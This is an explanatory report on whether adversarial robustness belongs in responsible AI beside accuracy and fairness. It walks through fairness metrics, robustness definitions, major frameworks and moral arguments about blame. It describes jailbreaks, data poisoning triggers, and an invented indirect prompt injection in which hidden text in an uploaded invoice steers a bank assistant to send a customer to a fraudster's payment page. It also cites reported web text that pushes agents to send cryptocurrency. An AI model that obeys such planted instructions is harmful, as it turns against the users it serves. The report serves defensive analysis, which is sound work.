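# Does adversarial robustness belong in responsible AI, alongside fairness and performance?

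## What do "responsible AI" and "adversarial robustness" mean, and what is in dispute?

Responsible AI means the practices and rules organisations use to try to make AI systems safe, fair, beneficial and able to perform as intended. This definition closely follows the one in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field. Organisations pursue responsible AI through a programme, meaning the staff, policies, tests and approvals used to vet a new system before people use it. Such programmes have become common. According to Stanford HAI, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11% in 2025.

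"Responsible AI" is still a loosely defined term. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on what makes an AI system trustworthy (a near-synonym in this literature) or on who has the authority to decide. Published lists of principles often mention security, but day to day, people tend to judge a system by whether it works well and treats people fairly. Adversarial robustness is how well a system keeps behaving as intended when someone deliberately tries to make it misbehave. People disagree about whether it belongs alongside performance and fairness.

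### Accuracy and fairness

A performance metric measures how well a system does its task on ordinary inputs. The simplest is accuracy, the share of outputs that are correct. A fairness metric measures how differently a system treats groups, or individuals who are similar in the ways that matter for the decision.

Two group metrics come up constantly. Take a system that sorts loan applicants into yes and no. Write Y = 1 if an applicant would in fact repay, Ŷ = 1 if the system predicts repayment, and S = 0 or 1 for the applicant's group. Statistical parity, also known as demographic parity, demands equal selection rates:

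P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1)

The upright bar means "given". Lenders must approve the same share of each group, regardless of who would have repaid. The metric is practical because one can check it without knowing how the loans turned out. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) report in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* that many legal and professional frameworks have adopted it.

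Equalized odds, the criterion set out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), demands equal error rates instead:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1), for y = 0 and for y = 1

With y = 0, the formula equates the false positive rate (FPR) across groups, which is the share of bad payers the system wrongly approves. With y = 1, it equates the true positive rate (TPR), the share of good payers the system rightly approves, and so also the share of good payers it wrongly rejects. *FairBED* (2026) describes equalized odds as "parity in error behaviour, not parity in selection rate".

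Equalized odds and demographic parity can conflict. Bargh and his co-authors invent a lender whose past applicants include 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 younger workers, of whom 200 did. If the system wrongly rejects 30% of the good payers and wrongly approves 30% of the bad payers in both groups, it satisfies equalized odds but selects 43% of the experienced workers and only 34% of the younger ones. If the lender retunes it to select 30% of each group while still approving 70% of the good payers, it wrongly approves 10% of the bad payers among the experienced workers and about 26% among the younger ones.

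This is arithmetic and no cleverer model will get round it. A group's selection rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the share of the group that repays. If both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR, their selection rates match only when

(p₀ − p₁)(TPR − FPR) = 0

So either the groups repay equally often, or the system approves good and bad payers at the same rate, which is no better than choosing at random. A programme that promises fairness must therefore choose a definition of it, even if nobody attacks the system.

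Accuracy and both fairness metrics are each a frequency over a sample of cases, and in the usual test nobody picked those cases to defeat the system. A lender can compute all three correctly and still learn very little about what happens when an applicant tries to fool the model.

### Robustness for a classifier

Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, define robustness in general as a system's ability to maintain specified acceptable behaviour when its inputs or operating conditions change. Some changes are unintended, such as a blurred camera image, a worn sensor, or a shift in customers from one year to the next. Adversarial robustness concerns changes that someone makes deliberately. The distinction matters for testing because, as Owotogbe and colleagues point out, evidence about one kind of change does not establish robustness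 under another.

For a classifier, a system that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, there is an exact definition. Let f be the classifier, x an input and y its correct category. Then f is robust at x, for changes of size ε, if

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the perturbation, or change, that an attacker adds to the input x, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The condition is that no change to x within size ε alters the correct output. If a permitted δ produces a wrong answer, the altered input x + δ is an adversarial example. There are several ways to measure the size of δ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, contrasts a limit on the change to each coordinate (each pixel, say) with a limit on the overall Euclidean length of the change. A classifier may be robust under one measure but not the other.

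Tiny changes to many inputs can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. A simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. An attacker who may shift each input by at most ε can raise the total most by increasing the inputs with positive weights and decreasing those with negative weights, each by ε. The total then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 10,000 pixels, weights of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.01, it rises by 1. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by only about 0.01. A model can therefore pass many tests with random noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than the noise.

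A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs at which it is robust in this sense. Nobody can try every δ, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) explains that the accuracy measured against any actual set of attacks is only an upper limit on robust accuracy. Developers often raise robust accuracy through adversarial training, in which they train the model on attacked inputs so that it resists similar attacks.

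Choosing ε and a way to measure it already makes a claim about the attacker. A threat model makes that claim more fully by specifying who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do. Their knowledge can range from complete (the "white-box" case, in which they have the model's inner workings and its training data) to almost none (the "black-box" case, in which they can do little more than send inputs and look at outputs). *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself, arguing that a claim of robustness without one is often impossible to refute.

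### Robustness for a language model

ε works poorly for language models because two requests can differ in every word and mean the same, while a single "not" can reverse a meaning, and most questions have more than one acceptable answer. Writers on these systems therefore use the looser idea of intended behaviour. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the European Union's AI Act, treats robustness against attack as a system's ability to keep operating as intended when users or third parties deliberately try to subvert its safeguards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a more demanding principle, "adversarial resilience", for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It covers detecting an attack and recovering from it as well as withstanding it.

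Three kinds of attack come up repeatedly in this report. The standard terms for them come from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

- A jailbreak is an input by which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user is the attacker.
- An indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The attacker is a third party who may never touch the system. The attack is possible because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel, so nothing reliably separates the user's request from a command that a stranger has planted in a document.
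- Data poisoning happens earlier. Someone tampers with the training data, and the model that comes out misbehaves, perhaps only when a particular phrase appears.

Attacks differ in who they harm, which matters here. An indirect prompt injection often harms the system's own user, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, and that user has done nothing wrong.

Organisations test AI systems by red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. They often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim under a stated threat model.

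### A bank's assistant

In an invented example used throughout, a bank gives its customers an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts and reads documents they upload. The bank's responsible AI programme has tested the assistant on several thousand ordinary questions, and it answered 95% correctly. Its error rate was the same for every customer group the bank compared. On yes-or-no questions, the rate of wrong yeses was also the same across groups, as was the rate of wrong noes.

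Now a customer uploads an invoice and asks how to pay it. The invoice came from a fraudster and contains a line of text that no human reader will notice. The line causes the assistant to send the customer to the fraudster's payment page, which looks like the bank's. In this threat model, the attacker wants money, knows only that the assistant reads uploaded documents, and can do nothing except write one. The case is invented, but Vassilev and colleagues list redirecting consumers to websites that imitate legitimate log-in pages as a possible use of indirect prompt injection.

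The 95% and the equal error rates still describe the assistant accurately under the conditions the bank tested, which did not include doctored invoices.

The bank could train the model to disregard commands inside documents, or it could leave the model alone and let the assistant display only links that bank staff have approved. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), use "robustness" only for the model's own resistance to attack. They argue that most companies have no immediate need of it because changes to the surrounding design can often remove the risk. Owotogbe and colleagues assess the whole system, and this report defines robustness the same way. Under that definition, a working link filter makes the assistant more robust even if the model inside it still produces the fraudulent address. Some of the disagreement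 over whether companies need robustness arises because people use the word in these two ways.

### Three disputes under one heading

"Does robustness belong in responsible AI?" can mean at least three things.

The conceptual dispute is over whether "responsible" includes resistance to attack. If it does, the bank is wrong to call its assistant responsible while the invoice trick works. The measurement dispute is over whether the bank's scorecard, which has figures for accuracy and for the gap between groups, should also have one for attacks. It is uncertain whether that figure would be meaningful beside the others, because it would depend on how hard and how skilfully somebody attacked the assistant. The organisational dispute is over whether the bank's responsible AI office, its security department, both, or a merged team should handle the invoice problem.

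Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. A bank director might hold that the assistant is not responsible until its vulnerability is fixed, but that the security department should fix it because its staff have spent their careers thinking about fraudsters and the fairness analysts have not. The director would be answering yes to the conceptual question and no to whether a single team should do both jobs. Those answers are consistent, and banks routinely make a similar distinction when they treat honest accounts as part of good management but keep the auditors separate from the managers. Conversely, a small firm may give both jobs to the same two people because it has no other staff, while considering the jobs unrelated.

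Scholars have taken similarly mixed positions. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) argue that risk management must include both AI safety, which means preventing harm that a system may do to people and the world, and AI security, which means protecting AI systems, their data and their users from deliberate attack. They also describe the two as differing in aims and expertise. Vassilev and colleagues hold that work on attacks may help to achieve safety and the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, but that it is "neither a complete solution to, nor a subset of" any one of them.

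One of the two main positions is that adversarial robustness belongs in responsible AI, because a system that outsiders can manipulate into harming its own users is not responsible, however well it scores. Supporters of this view see the bank's 95% score and its equal error rates as promises to customers, which mean little if any fraudster can break them with a line of hidden text.

Opponents of including adversarial robustness answer that defending against attackers belongs to security, a separate discipline with its own methods and experts. They think responsible AI should judge how a system treats people when it runs as its makers intended. In their view, the fraudulent invoice is a crime against the bank and its customer, and should be handled by people who deal with crime.

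## Do definitions of responsible AI already include security?

Most definitions of responsible AI include security, at least by name. Stanford HAI cites the same four documents for security, safety and robustness: the European Union's 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, the AI principles of the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy countries), the US AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. All four name both security and fairness, but they differ on which other qualities they group with security, and they leave largely open who should test for it and how.

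### The four documents

Experts appointed by the European Commission wrote the Ethics Guidelines, which set seven requirements for trustworthy AI. One requirement is technical robustness and safety. According to PANELFIT, a European project on the ethics and law of information technology, the experts split it into four parts: "resilience to attack and security", a fallback plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. The guidelines therefore put accuracy and resistance to attack under the same requirement, and fairness under a different one. The bank's 95% score and its trouble with invoices both fall under technical robustness and safety, and the bank has reported on only part of that requirement.

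CSER, a Cambridge research centre that studies extreme risks, advised the experts in its comments on the draft to treat robustness and safety as stand-alone requirements. It argued that nobody would call a bridge trustworthy if it were unreliable or could not withstand an attack. The final guidelines put robustness and safety under one heading, together with accuracy.

The OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)* asks that AI systems work appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", without posing unreasonable safety or security risks. The OECD's explanation of the principle includes digital security risks among the conditions a robust system must withstand. This wording covers the bank's case fairly well, since an invoice with hidden instructions is surely an adverse condition, even if the customer who uploads it is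 not misusing the system. How much protection the bank owes its customers depends on which risks count as "unreasonable", and the OECD leaves governments to work out how far existing laws, such as consumer protection, already settle that. Fairness appears in a separate principle, alongside privacy and human rights.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the relevant chapter of the US framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, with separate entries for "safe", "secure and resilient" and "fair – with harmful bias managed". Under "secure and resilient", it names adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or training data as common concerns. It puts robustness in the general sense under "valid and reliable", alongside accuracy, so adversarial robustness falls partly under each of these two entries.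 NIST is revising the framework, so the arrangement may change.

NIST also comes closest to settling the case of the bank's assistant. It says trustworthiness is "only as strong as its weakest characteristics", so a high accuracy score and equal error rates cannot make up for the invoice trick. But it adds that the characteristics rarely all apply in every setting and that organisations must use judgement in trading them off. A bank could reasonably say that attacks matter little for an internal forecasting tool that no outsider can reach, but hardly for an assistant that reads documents written by strangers. NIST's examples of undesirable systems are those that are highly secure but unfair, accurate but opaque, or inaccurate but secure, private and transparent. They do not include a fair and accurate system that outsiders can manipulate, although the remark about weakest characteristics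 covers it.

ISO's *Information technology* (2023), known as ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Its introduction names "security, safety, fairness, transparency" among the concerns that an organisation's processes should handle. An informative annex, which organisations don't have to follow, suggests objectives to consider. Cohlmia (2024), in *ISO 42001*, previewed that annex and listed fairness, security, safety, privacy and robustness as separate items. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary of the companion standard on AI risk, shows the same separation. ISO/IEC 42001 does require organisations to assess and treat their AI risks and to set their own criteria for which risks they will accept. The European standards body CEN adopted its text without changes in March 2026.

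One could object that the European, OECD and US documents mostly use the term "trustworthy AI", and that trustworthiness describes a system while responsibility describes people. This objection applies less to ISO's standard, which concerns the conduct of organisations and aims to help them develop and use AI "responsibly". The standard also includes security in its list.

### Stanford's three layers

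Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index sorts the dimensions of responsible AI into three layers. The first covers what AI systems should achieve, and its nine dimensions include reliability, fairness, privacy and transparency. The second covers how organisations manage risks and consists of security, safety and robustness. The third covers governance, including who answers for a system's outcomes and how people can contest them.

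A middle position in the dispute is that security is part of responsible AI, but as a control that protects the qualities people want rather than as one of those qualities. This view has some merit, because a bank customer wants the correct payment page and cares about resistance to prompt injection only as a way of getting it.

This boundary is hard to maintain, though. Stanford HAI's definition of responsible AI lists "safe" first among the goals, yet its framework places safety among the controls. The framework puts privacy in the first layer, but its example is end-to-end encryption in a messaging app, which is a defence against eavesdroppers. A control can also be essential, as brakes are to a car.

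A specific attack can also easily fall between the categories in the framework's examples. For security, Stanford HAI describes a school that keeps its tutoring system's data and models on well-protected servers and trains its staff. The definition of robustness includes "adversarial events", but the example is a food chain predicting demand during bad weather, concerts and sporting events. Simulated attacks appear only under safety, in an example about an industrial control system. A bank that did everything in the security and robustness examples would still have the invoice problem, because the fraudster doesn't need access to its servers and the fraud doesn't depend on events like bad weather.

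### The fairness tradition

Although the main documents all name security, it often seems like an addition to responsible AI, partly because of the research that shaped the field. A community of researchers formed around fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning, and published principles for accountable algorithms. They typically worried about systems that harm people while doing what their owners want, such as a hiring filter that passes over qualified women. The owner and developer are the people to hold to account for such harm, which can happen without an intruder.

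The metrics reflect this, since neither statistical parity nor equalized odds accounts for an attacker. This is an inference from the tradition's name and mathematics, not from a count of its papers, and its members may still have thought attacks important. But it suggests why a programme built on their tools could assess fairness thoroughly without considering attackers.

A similar division appears in recent work that explicitly includes security. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on large general-purpose models, defines responsibility as the alignment of a model's behaviour with ethical principles and societal values, and names fairness, privacy, security and transparency as aspects of it. The survey limits its scope to models "used as intended by their developers" and leaves deliberate misuse, such as for disinformation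 or cyberattacks, to separate bodies of work. Yet it also includes a chapter on attacks on models and defences against them.

Presumably they mean to separate attacks on a model from the use of a working model to attack someone else. The distinction is sensible, but a jailbreak fits both categories, because the user attacks the model in order to misuse it. In the invoice case, the customer uses the assistant exactly as the bank intended, and the attack still succeeds.

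### How many guidelines mention security?

The best-known count of principles in AI ethics guidelines is now old, and it gives no separate figure for security. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 sets of guidelines from companies, governments, universities and others, ending their search in April 2019. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and non-maleficence, the principle of doing no harm, in 60. They included security in non-maleficence, along with safety, harm, protection, precaution and several other terms, so a document that promised only to avoid harm counted the same as one that demanded defences against hackers.

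So at most 60 of the 84 guidelines include security under that heading, and the real number may be much lower. Some guidelines also raised data security when discussing privacy. Jobin and colleagues report that the guidelines mainly understood harm as discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. They cite six documents for the more specific worry about deliberate misuse through cyberwarfare and malicious hacking, but even that phrase doesn't make clear whether the AI system is the hacker's weapon or target.

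There was some reason to group the terms, since keeping people safe from a system partly depends on securing it against attackers. *Safety and Robustness*, a taxonomy of the area, observes that research on adversarial attacks and data poisoning has blurred the distinction between safety and security. But because the coding combines the terms, the 60 doesn't show that most guidelines demand security.

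Later reviews covered more documents but found no firmer agreement. A Council of Europe review of 116 guidelines (2020) found that they tended to share generic principles but "sharply disagree" about what to do in practice, and that no single principle appeared in all of them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 and found most of them non-binding and superficial about practical application. Jobin and colleagues had already noted that guidelines often referred to "responsible AI" but rarely defined responsibility. The reviews are good evidence that people who write guidelines agree on a vocabulary. They also predate the spread of assistants like the bank's, so there was little reason for the guidelines to address instructions hidden in documents.

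### What developers publish

Companies pay attention to the lists. In a 2025 survey by Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey, 36% of respondents said ISO/IEC 42001 influenced their responsible AI practices, and 33% said the NIST framework did. Organisations averaged 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale, where 2 means they are still integrating their practices and 3 means all the necessary ones are in place. The survey did not include China.

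A better check is whether developers publish test results. Stanford HAI looked at seven prominent models from 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and recorded which results their developers reported on nine shared benchmarks of general capability and nine of safety and responsible AI. Developers reported 36 of 63 possible results for capability and five of 63 for safety and responsible AI. Claude Opus 4.5 had three of those five, GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large had one each, and the other four models had none.

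On this evidence, developers report results for both fairness and security far less often than for capability. Only one of the nine responsible AI benchmarks, BBQ, tests fairness and bias, and at most two of the seven developers reported it, since GPT-5.2's only entry is for StrongREJECT, a jailbreak test.

Stanford HAI counts four security benchmarks, which also measure different things. HarmBench and StrongREJECT test whether a model complies with harmful requests. Cybench measures how well a model can carry out hacking tasks, and WMDP measures how much it knows that might help someone build weapons. The bank could infer from a high Cybench score that its model is good at hacking, but not whether the model can resist a hacker. None of the nine benchmarks tests whether a model follows commands hidden in an uploaded invoice.

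Developers may have run tests even where the table has an empty cell. Stanford HAI says that the leading developers conduct internal evaluations and red teaming but rarely disclose the results in a form that outsiders can compare. It also acknowledges that fairness is hard to score universally, because a metric that suits a hiring tool may not suit a clinic. It considers jailbreak resistance more uniformly applicable, so difficulty of scoring is a weaker excuse for not reporting those results. Stanford HAI had noted the same reporting gap in its 2024 and 2025 reports. The table only covers models up to 2025, and developers may report differently on the models that have replaced them.

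### Whose job is it?

Several of the documents that include security in responsible AI leave much of the security work to existing cybersecurity guidance and standards. NIST refers readers to its existing cybersecurity guidance. Cohlmia notes that ISO/IEC 42001 is not meant to replace ISO/IEC 27001, the established standard for information security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How ISO 42001 Strengthens AI Cybersecurity and Data Privacy*, an expert, Thirlwell, similarly considers the AI standard unsuitable as comprehensive security guidance and recommends using the older standard alongside it. This approach is partly reasonable. As NIST's *AI Research* observes, some of the cybersecurity risks of AI systems are the same as those of any other software, and companies already employ people to deal with them.

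But the handover can leave a gap. ISO/IEC 42001 defines information security as preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. In the invoice case, nobody steals the bank's records, alters them or blocks access to them. A broad reading of "integrity" might cover the false payment address that the assistant shows the customer. If the security department read the definition more narrowly, it could find nothing wrong with the system, and the responsible AI office could also miss the problem because it checked only the 95% score and the equal error rates.

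## Can a system that is open to manipulation be called responsible?

A list of principles can put security next to fairness without giving a reason, and anyone who dislikes the list can write another. People who think a manipulable system is irresponsible need an argument that would hold even if no official document mentioned security. One such argument starts from ordinary ideas about carelessness:

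1. To call an AI system responsible is to say that the people who make and run it took reasonable care against foreseeable harm to the people it affects.
2. If strangers can reach a system and gain something by manipulating it, it is foreseeable that some of them will try.
3. Harm to a person is no smaller because an attacker caused it.
4. So reasonable care includes care against attackers.
5. If an attacker can easily turn a system against its users, its makers and operators have not taken that care.
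6. So such a system is not responsible, however accurate or fair it is.

Step 5 holds only if the system's makers could have taken some reasonable precaution and did not. A system may be easy to attack because nobody has yet found a defence, and that alone doesn't make its makers careless. The bank could have taken a precaution, for example by letting its assistant display only approved links.

Opponents can also reject premise 1, since it is a claim about what a word means. They might say that a responsible system is one that treats people properly when it runs as intended. But a lender that never checks whether its model turns away good payers from one group is at fault even if it meant no harm, because it could have foreseen the problem and looked for it. It would be odd to hold the lender to that standard for accidents but not for harms that a criminal is trying to cause. *The Montréal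 Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of principles from a university-led team, says more generally that everyone involved in developing AI must anticipate the adverse consequences of its use "as far as possible" and take appropriate measures to avoid them. People who value fairness for its own sake, and not only because unfairness does harm, can still accept the argument, because it requires only that reasonable care be one condition of responsibility among others.

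Premise 2 is now hard to deny for assistants that read strangers' documents. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Later the same month, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) described four research teams that had broken AI agents within ten days through the same flaw. Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports that criminals were developing tools for these attacks by August. A bank that launches a document-reading assistant today therefore cannot claim that it didn't expect the invoice trick.

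Two invented cases in Bazargan-Forward's *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (2016) support premise 3. In the first, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the second, the worker forgets to set the parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. If the damage is the same, the owners lose as much in both cases, and the vandal's involvement does not make the worker's lapse any less bad. An attacker may well do more damage than the wind, because an attacker can seek out the most expensive house.

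### Who holds this view

Several writers hold something close to this conclusion. Creese, a professor of cybersecurity at Oxford, writes in the 2023 article *Why we need cybersecurity of AI* that there is "surely a fiduciary, as well as an ethical, responsibility" not to expose investments in AI to unacceptable cyber risk. Creese also expects attackers to deliberately make systems produce unethical output, perhaps to extort a ransom. If that happens, an organisation can hardly separate its work on ethics from its work on security.

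In *AI and cyber security*, its 2024 guidance for managers, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls cyber security a "necessary precondition" for qualities that include fairness, safety and reliability. The same sentence appears in international guidelines published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023). Technology Networks' *Cars Require Regular Inspection, Why Should AI Models Be Any Different?* calls for thorough inspection of robustness as a "must-have standard". *Responsible AI Challenges in End-to-end Machine Learning* (2021) and *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) both count resistance to attack as part of responsible AI, as the official documents do, but defining responsible AI this way does not show that resistance to attack belongs in it.

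In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017) discuss Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew within 24 hours, after users had led it to post racist and antisemitic messages. Microsoft had built filters and stress-tested the bot, and it blamed a coordinated attack. Miller et al. respond that software that learns from the public is always vulnerable in this way, so its developers should expect trouble. They argue that these developers owe an "additional burden of care" and that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse".

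Their argument is about software that changes as people use it, which the bank's assistant may not do. But they justify the extra burden on the grounds that developers can't predict how such software will behave, and that is also true of language models.

The remark about ignorance goes too far if it covers everything a program might do. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that several ethical traditions object to holding people responsible for outcomes they could not reasonably have foreseen despite being diligent. A more defensible reading is that developers must foresee the kind of attack but not the exact one. According to Philosophy News, the business ethicist Daryl Koehn similarly holds businesses responsible for consequences that a reasonable person could anticipate, and judges them less harshly for the rest. The bank had to foresee that somebody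 would eventually upload a document with commands in it, but not this particular invoice.

### Blaming the attacker

Many people feel that the fraudster is to blame, not the bank, because the fraudster wrote the invoice. The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, whom Bazargan-Forward quotes, state this as a principle. When a second person freely and knowingly sets out to do the harm, that act is "normally held to relieve the first actor of criminal responsibility". Virus Bulletin's *We need to talk* (2019), a conference paper on the ethics of the security profession, records a cruder version, which security professionals use as an excuse: "Exploits don't torture people. People torture people." (An exploit is a means of taking advantage of a flaw in software.) The speaker was alarmed that several colleagues thought technology and ethics were unrelated.

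The attacker is to blame, but the maker may be too. Bazargan-Forward argues that if the vandal escapes, the owners of the damaged property have a moral right to demand compensation from the worker who left the keys. The vandal still acts worse than the worker. The vandal also wrongs the worker, by using the mistake for a purpose the worker rejects and so making the worker liable for the damage. On this account, the fraudster wrongs both the customer and the bank, and the bank still owes the customer something.

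Blomberg (2023) goes further in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, using an example in which Stringer wants Mouzone dead. Stringer truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and Omar freely decides to take revenge, as Stringer expected. Blomberg argues that Stringer can be as blameworthy for the killing as if he had fired the gun himself, even though the law would not convict him of murder. The bank's moral position is much better than Stringer's because it doesn't want the fraud to happen. Blomberg thinks it plausible that people who carelessly bring about someone else's wrongdoing are responsible for it but less than fully blameworthy. Many philosophers deny even this and would say that only Omar can be to blame for what he did.

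The argument from manipulability does not depend on that dispute, because it concerns the care the bank took before any fraudster appeared. A bank that leaves the weakness in place is equally careless whether or not anyone attacks it.

The bank is further from the harm than the fraudster and may add less to the risk. Suppose that leaving the weakness in place raises the chance that a given fraudster will try by 20 percentage points, and that an attempt succeeds half the time. The bank has then added 10 points of risk, and the fraudster who tries has added 50. But Bazargan-Forward shows that when several people can use the same opening, whoever left it can add more risk than one of those people. Suppose the opening makes one person 95% likely to act, with a 95% chance of doing harm, for a risk of about 90%. A second person might also use it but would have only a 5% chance of doing harm. Whoever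 left the opening has created far more risk than that second person. An assistant with a million customers is a similar case, because the bank has exposed all of them and any one fraudster may catch only a few.

Some evidence suggests that a developer's involvement reduces how much people see others as causing a harm. In the experiments in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged the developer of an AI system to be highly causal despite its distance from the harm, and this lowered the causal role they gave to the human user, though not to the AI. Judging causes is different from assigning blame, but people who campaign to hold developers responsible should probably take care not to make attackers look less guilty.

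### No system is perfectly robust

A more technical objection is that nobody can build an assistant that resists every attack. The NCSC explains why in a post that compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for ordinary data, such as a name. Programmers can stop SQL injection by writing queries so that the database never treats the input as a command. Language models lack this protection because they take in instructions and data together. The NCSC therefore concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

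If responsibility required perfect robustness, no assistant that reads strangers' documents could be called responsible, and we could no longer use the word to distinguish a careful bank from a careless one. The requirement would also be unfair, because we don't ordinarily blame people for what they couldn't prevent.

The argument does not require perfection, however. The lawyer Jane Chong addressed the same excuse in ordinary software. According to Lawfare's *Bad Code*, the industry had long worked on the principle of "user beware", and courts tended to assume that because coding errors were inevitable, vendors could not be liable for any of them. Spencer reports Chong's reply that some errors are inevitable but one product can still be safer than another. Chong cites a figure that a tenth of vulnerabilities accounted for 90% of all exposures, so a vendor who fixed that tenth would have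 removed most of the danger. That proportion may not hold for AI systems, but the same reasoning applies. A writer in Communications of the ACM describes neglect in software as "a failure of degree", meaning a failure to take enough trouble.

Makers also have more power to prevent harm than the objection implies. They may be unable to make a model resist every injection, but they can decide what to connect it to. The Record reports the NCSC's advice to manage the remaining risk through careful design, building and operation, which might mean limiting what people use these systems for. The Decoder, a news site, says it's hard to justify using AI agents for sensitive tasks like banking until someone fixes the flaw. Such limits can make the systems less useful. The Record notes that one proposed fix would, as its author acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Whether a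 limit is worthwhile depends partly on how much capability is lost, but a maker who knows that no complete defence exists has more reason to consider one.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to the online scams that target people, and says it will need to keep strengthening its defences. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks con artists use on people. The Decoder objects that this comparison shifts responsibility onto users. Although people can learn to spot scams, only OpenAI can fix its model.

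The comparison is fairer if we consider the person's employer. When a forger fools a bank clerk, people judge the bank by whether it trained the clerk and required a second signature for large payments, not by the fraud alone. We can ask similar questions about the assistant.

### Responsible people and responsible systems

Another objection is that only people can be responsible, and that it makes no sense to praise or blame software. Andrew Ng's *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (2025) comes close to this view. Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, compares AI to a laptop, whose safety depends on how someone uses it. He prefers the term "responsible AI" to "AI safety" because it puts the duty on people to avoid building harmful applications and to discourage harmful uses.

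Ng also allows that some products are unsafe because of how they are built, such as an aeroplane that is likely to have an accident even with an attentive and skilled pilot. The bank's assistant is more like that aeroplane than the laptop, because the customer who uploads the invoice uses it properly and the fault lies in what the bank built. The assistant is also an application, and Ng thinks it makes sense to talk about safety at that level. Ng's view is therefore an objection to calling a general-purpose model responsible or irresponsible, but it still allows us to judge the bank.

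Supporters of the argument can accept the point about grammar, since premise 1 already uses "a responsible system" as shorthand for the conduct of the people behind it. A system that acts independently still has people behind it. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues that humans, including developers, often remain at least partly responsible for what autonomous agents do, even though it may seem that nobody is.

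If "responsible" describes a firm's conduct, then robustness is evidence of responsibility, not responsibility itself. A firm that took no precautions may own a robust system by luck, and even a careful firm's system may have a weakness that nobody could have found. The same model may also be part of a responsible product at one company and an irresponsible one at another, depending on what each lets it do. Robustness is certainly not enough for responsibility. In a case study by Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, the developers of a chatbot for education and entertainment said they had learned that robustness alone does not guarantee responsible deployment.

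### Who attacks whom

In the cases so far, the victim has been a customer who did nothing wrong, but some attacks have no such victim. If a user jailbreaks an assistant to get a rude poem, it's hard to see whom the maker has wronged. The argument is strongest when a third party attacks the user, weaker when a user harms someone else, and weakest when a user harms only themselves.

A third party hid the attack in the invoice. The customer can't see the hidden text, doesn't know how the assistant handles it, and couldn't fix the assistant. For this reason, the NCSC says the burden of using AI safely should not fall on individual users, and that developers should take responsibility for their customers' security. The customer also had good reason to trust the assistant, because the bank supplied it.

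Suppose a customer jailbreaks the assistant into writing messages in the bank's style and uses them to trick a neighbour into giving up a password. The neighbour did not consent to any of this and may not know the assistant exists. The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility, which *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* applies to the makers of hacking tools, by default holds everyone who causally contributed to an outcome fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. That default would include the company that delivered the messages, though Floridi allows it to be overridden.

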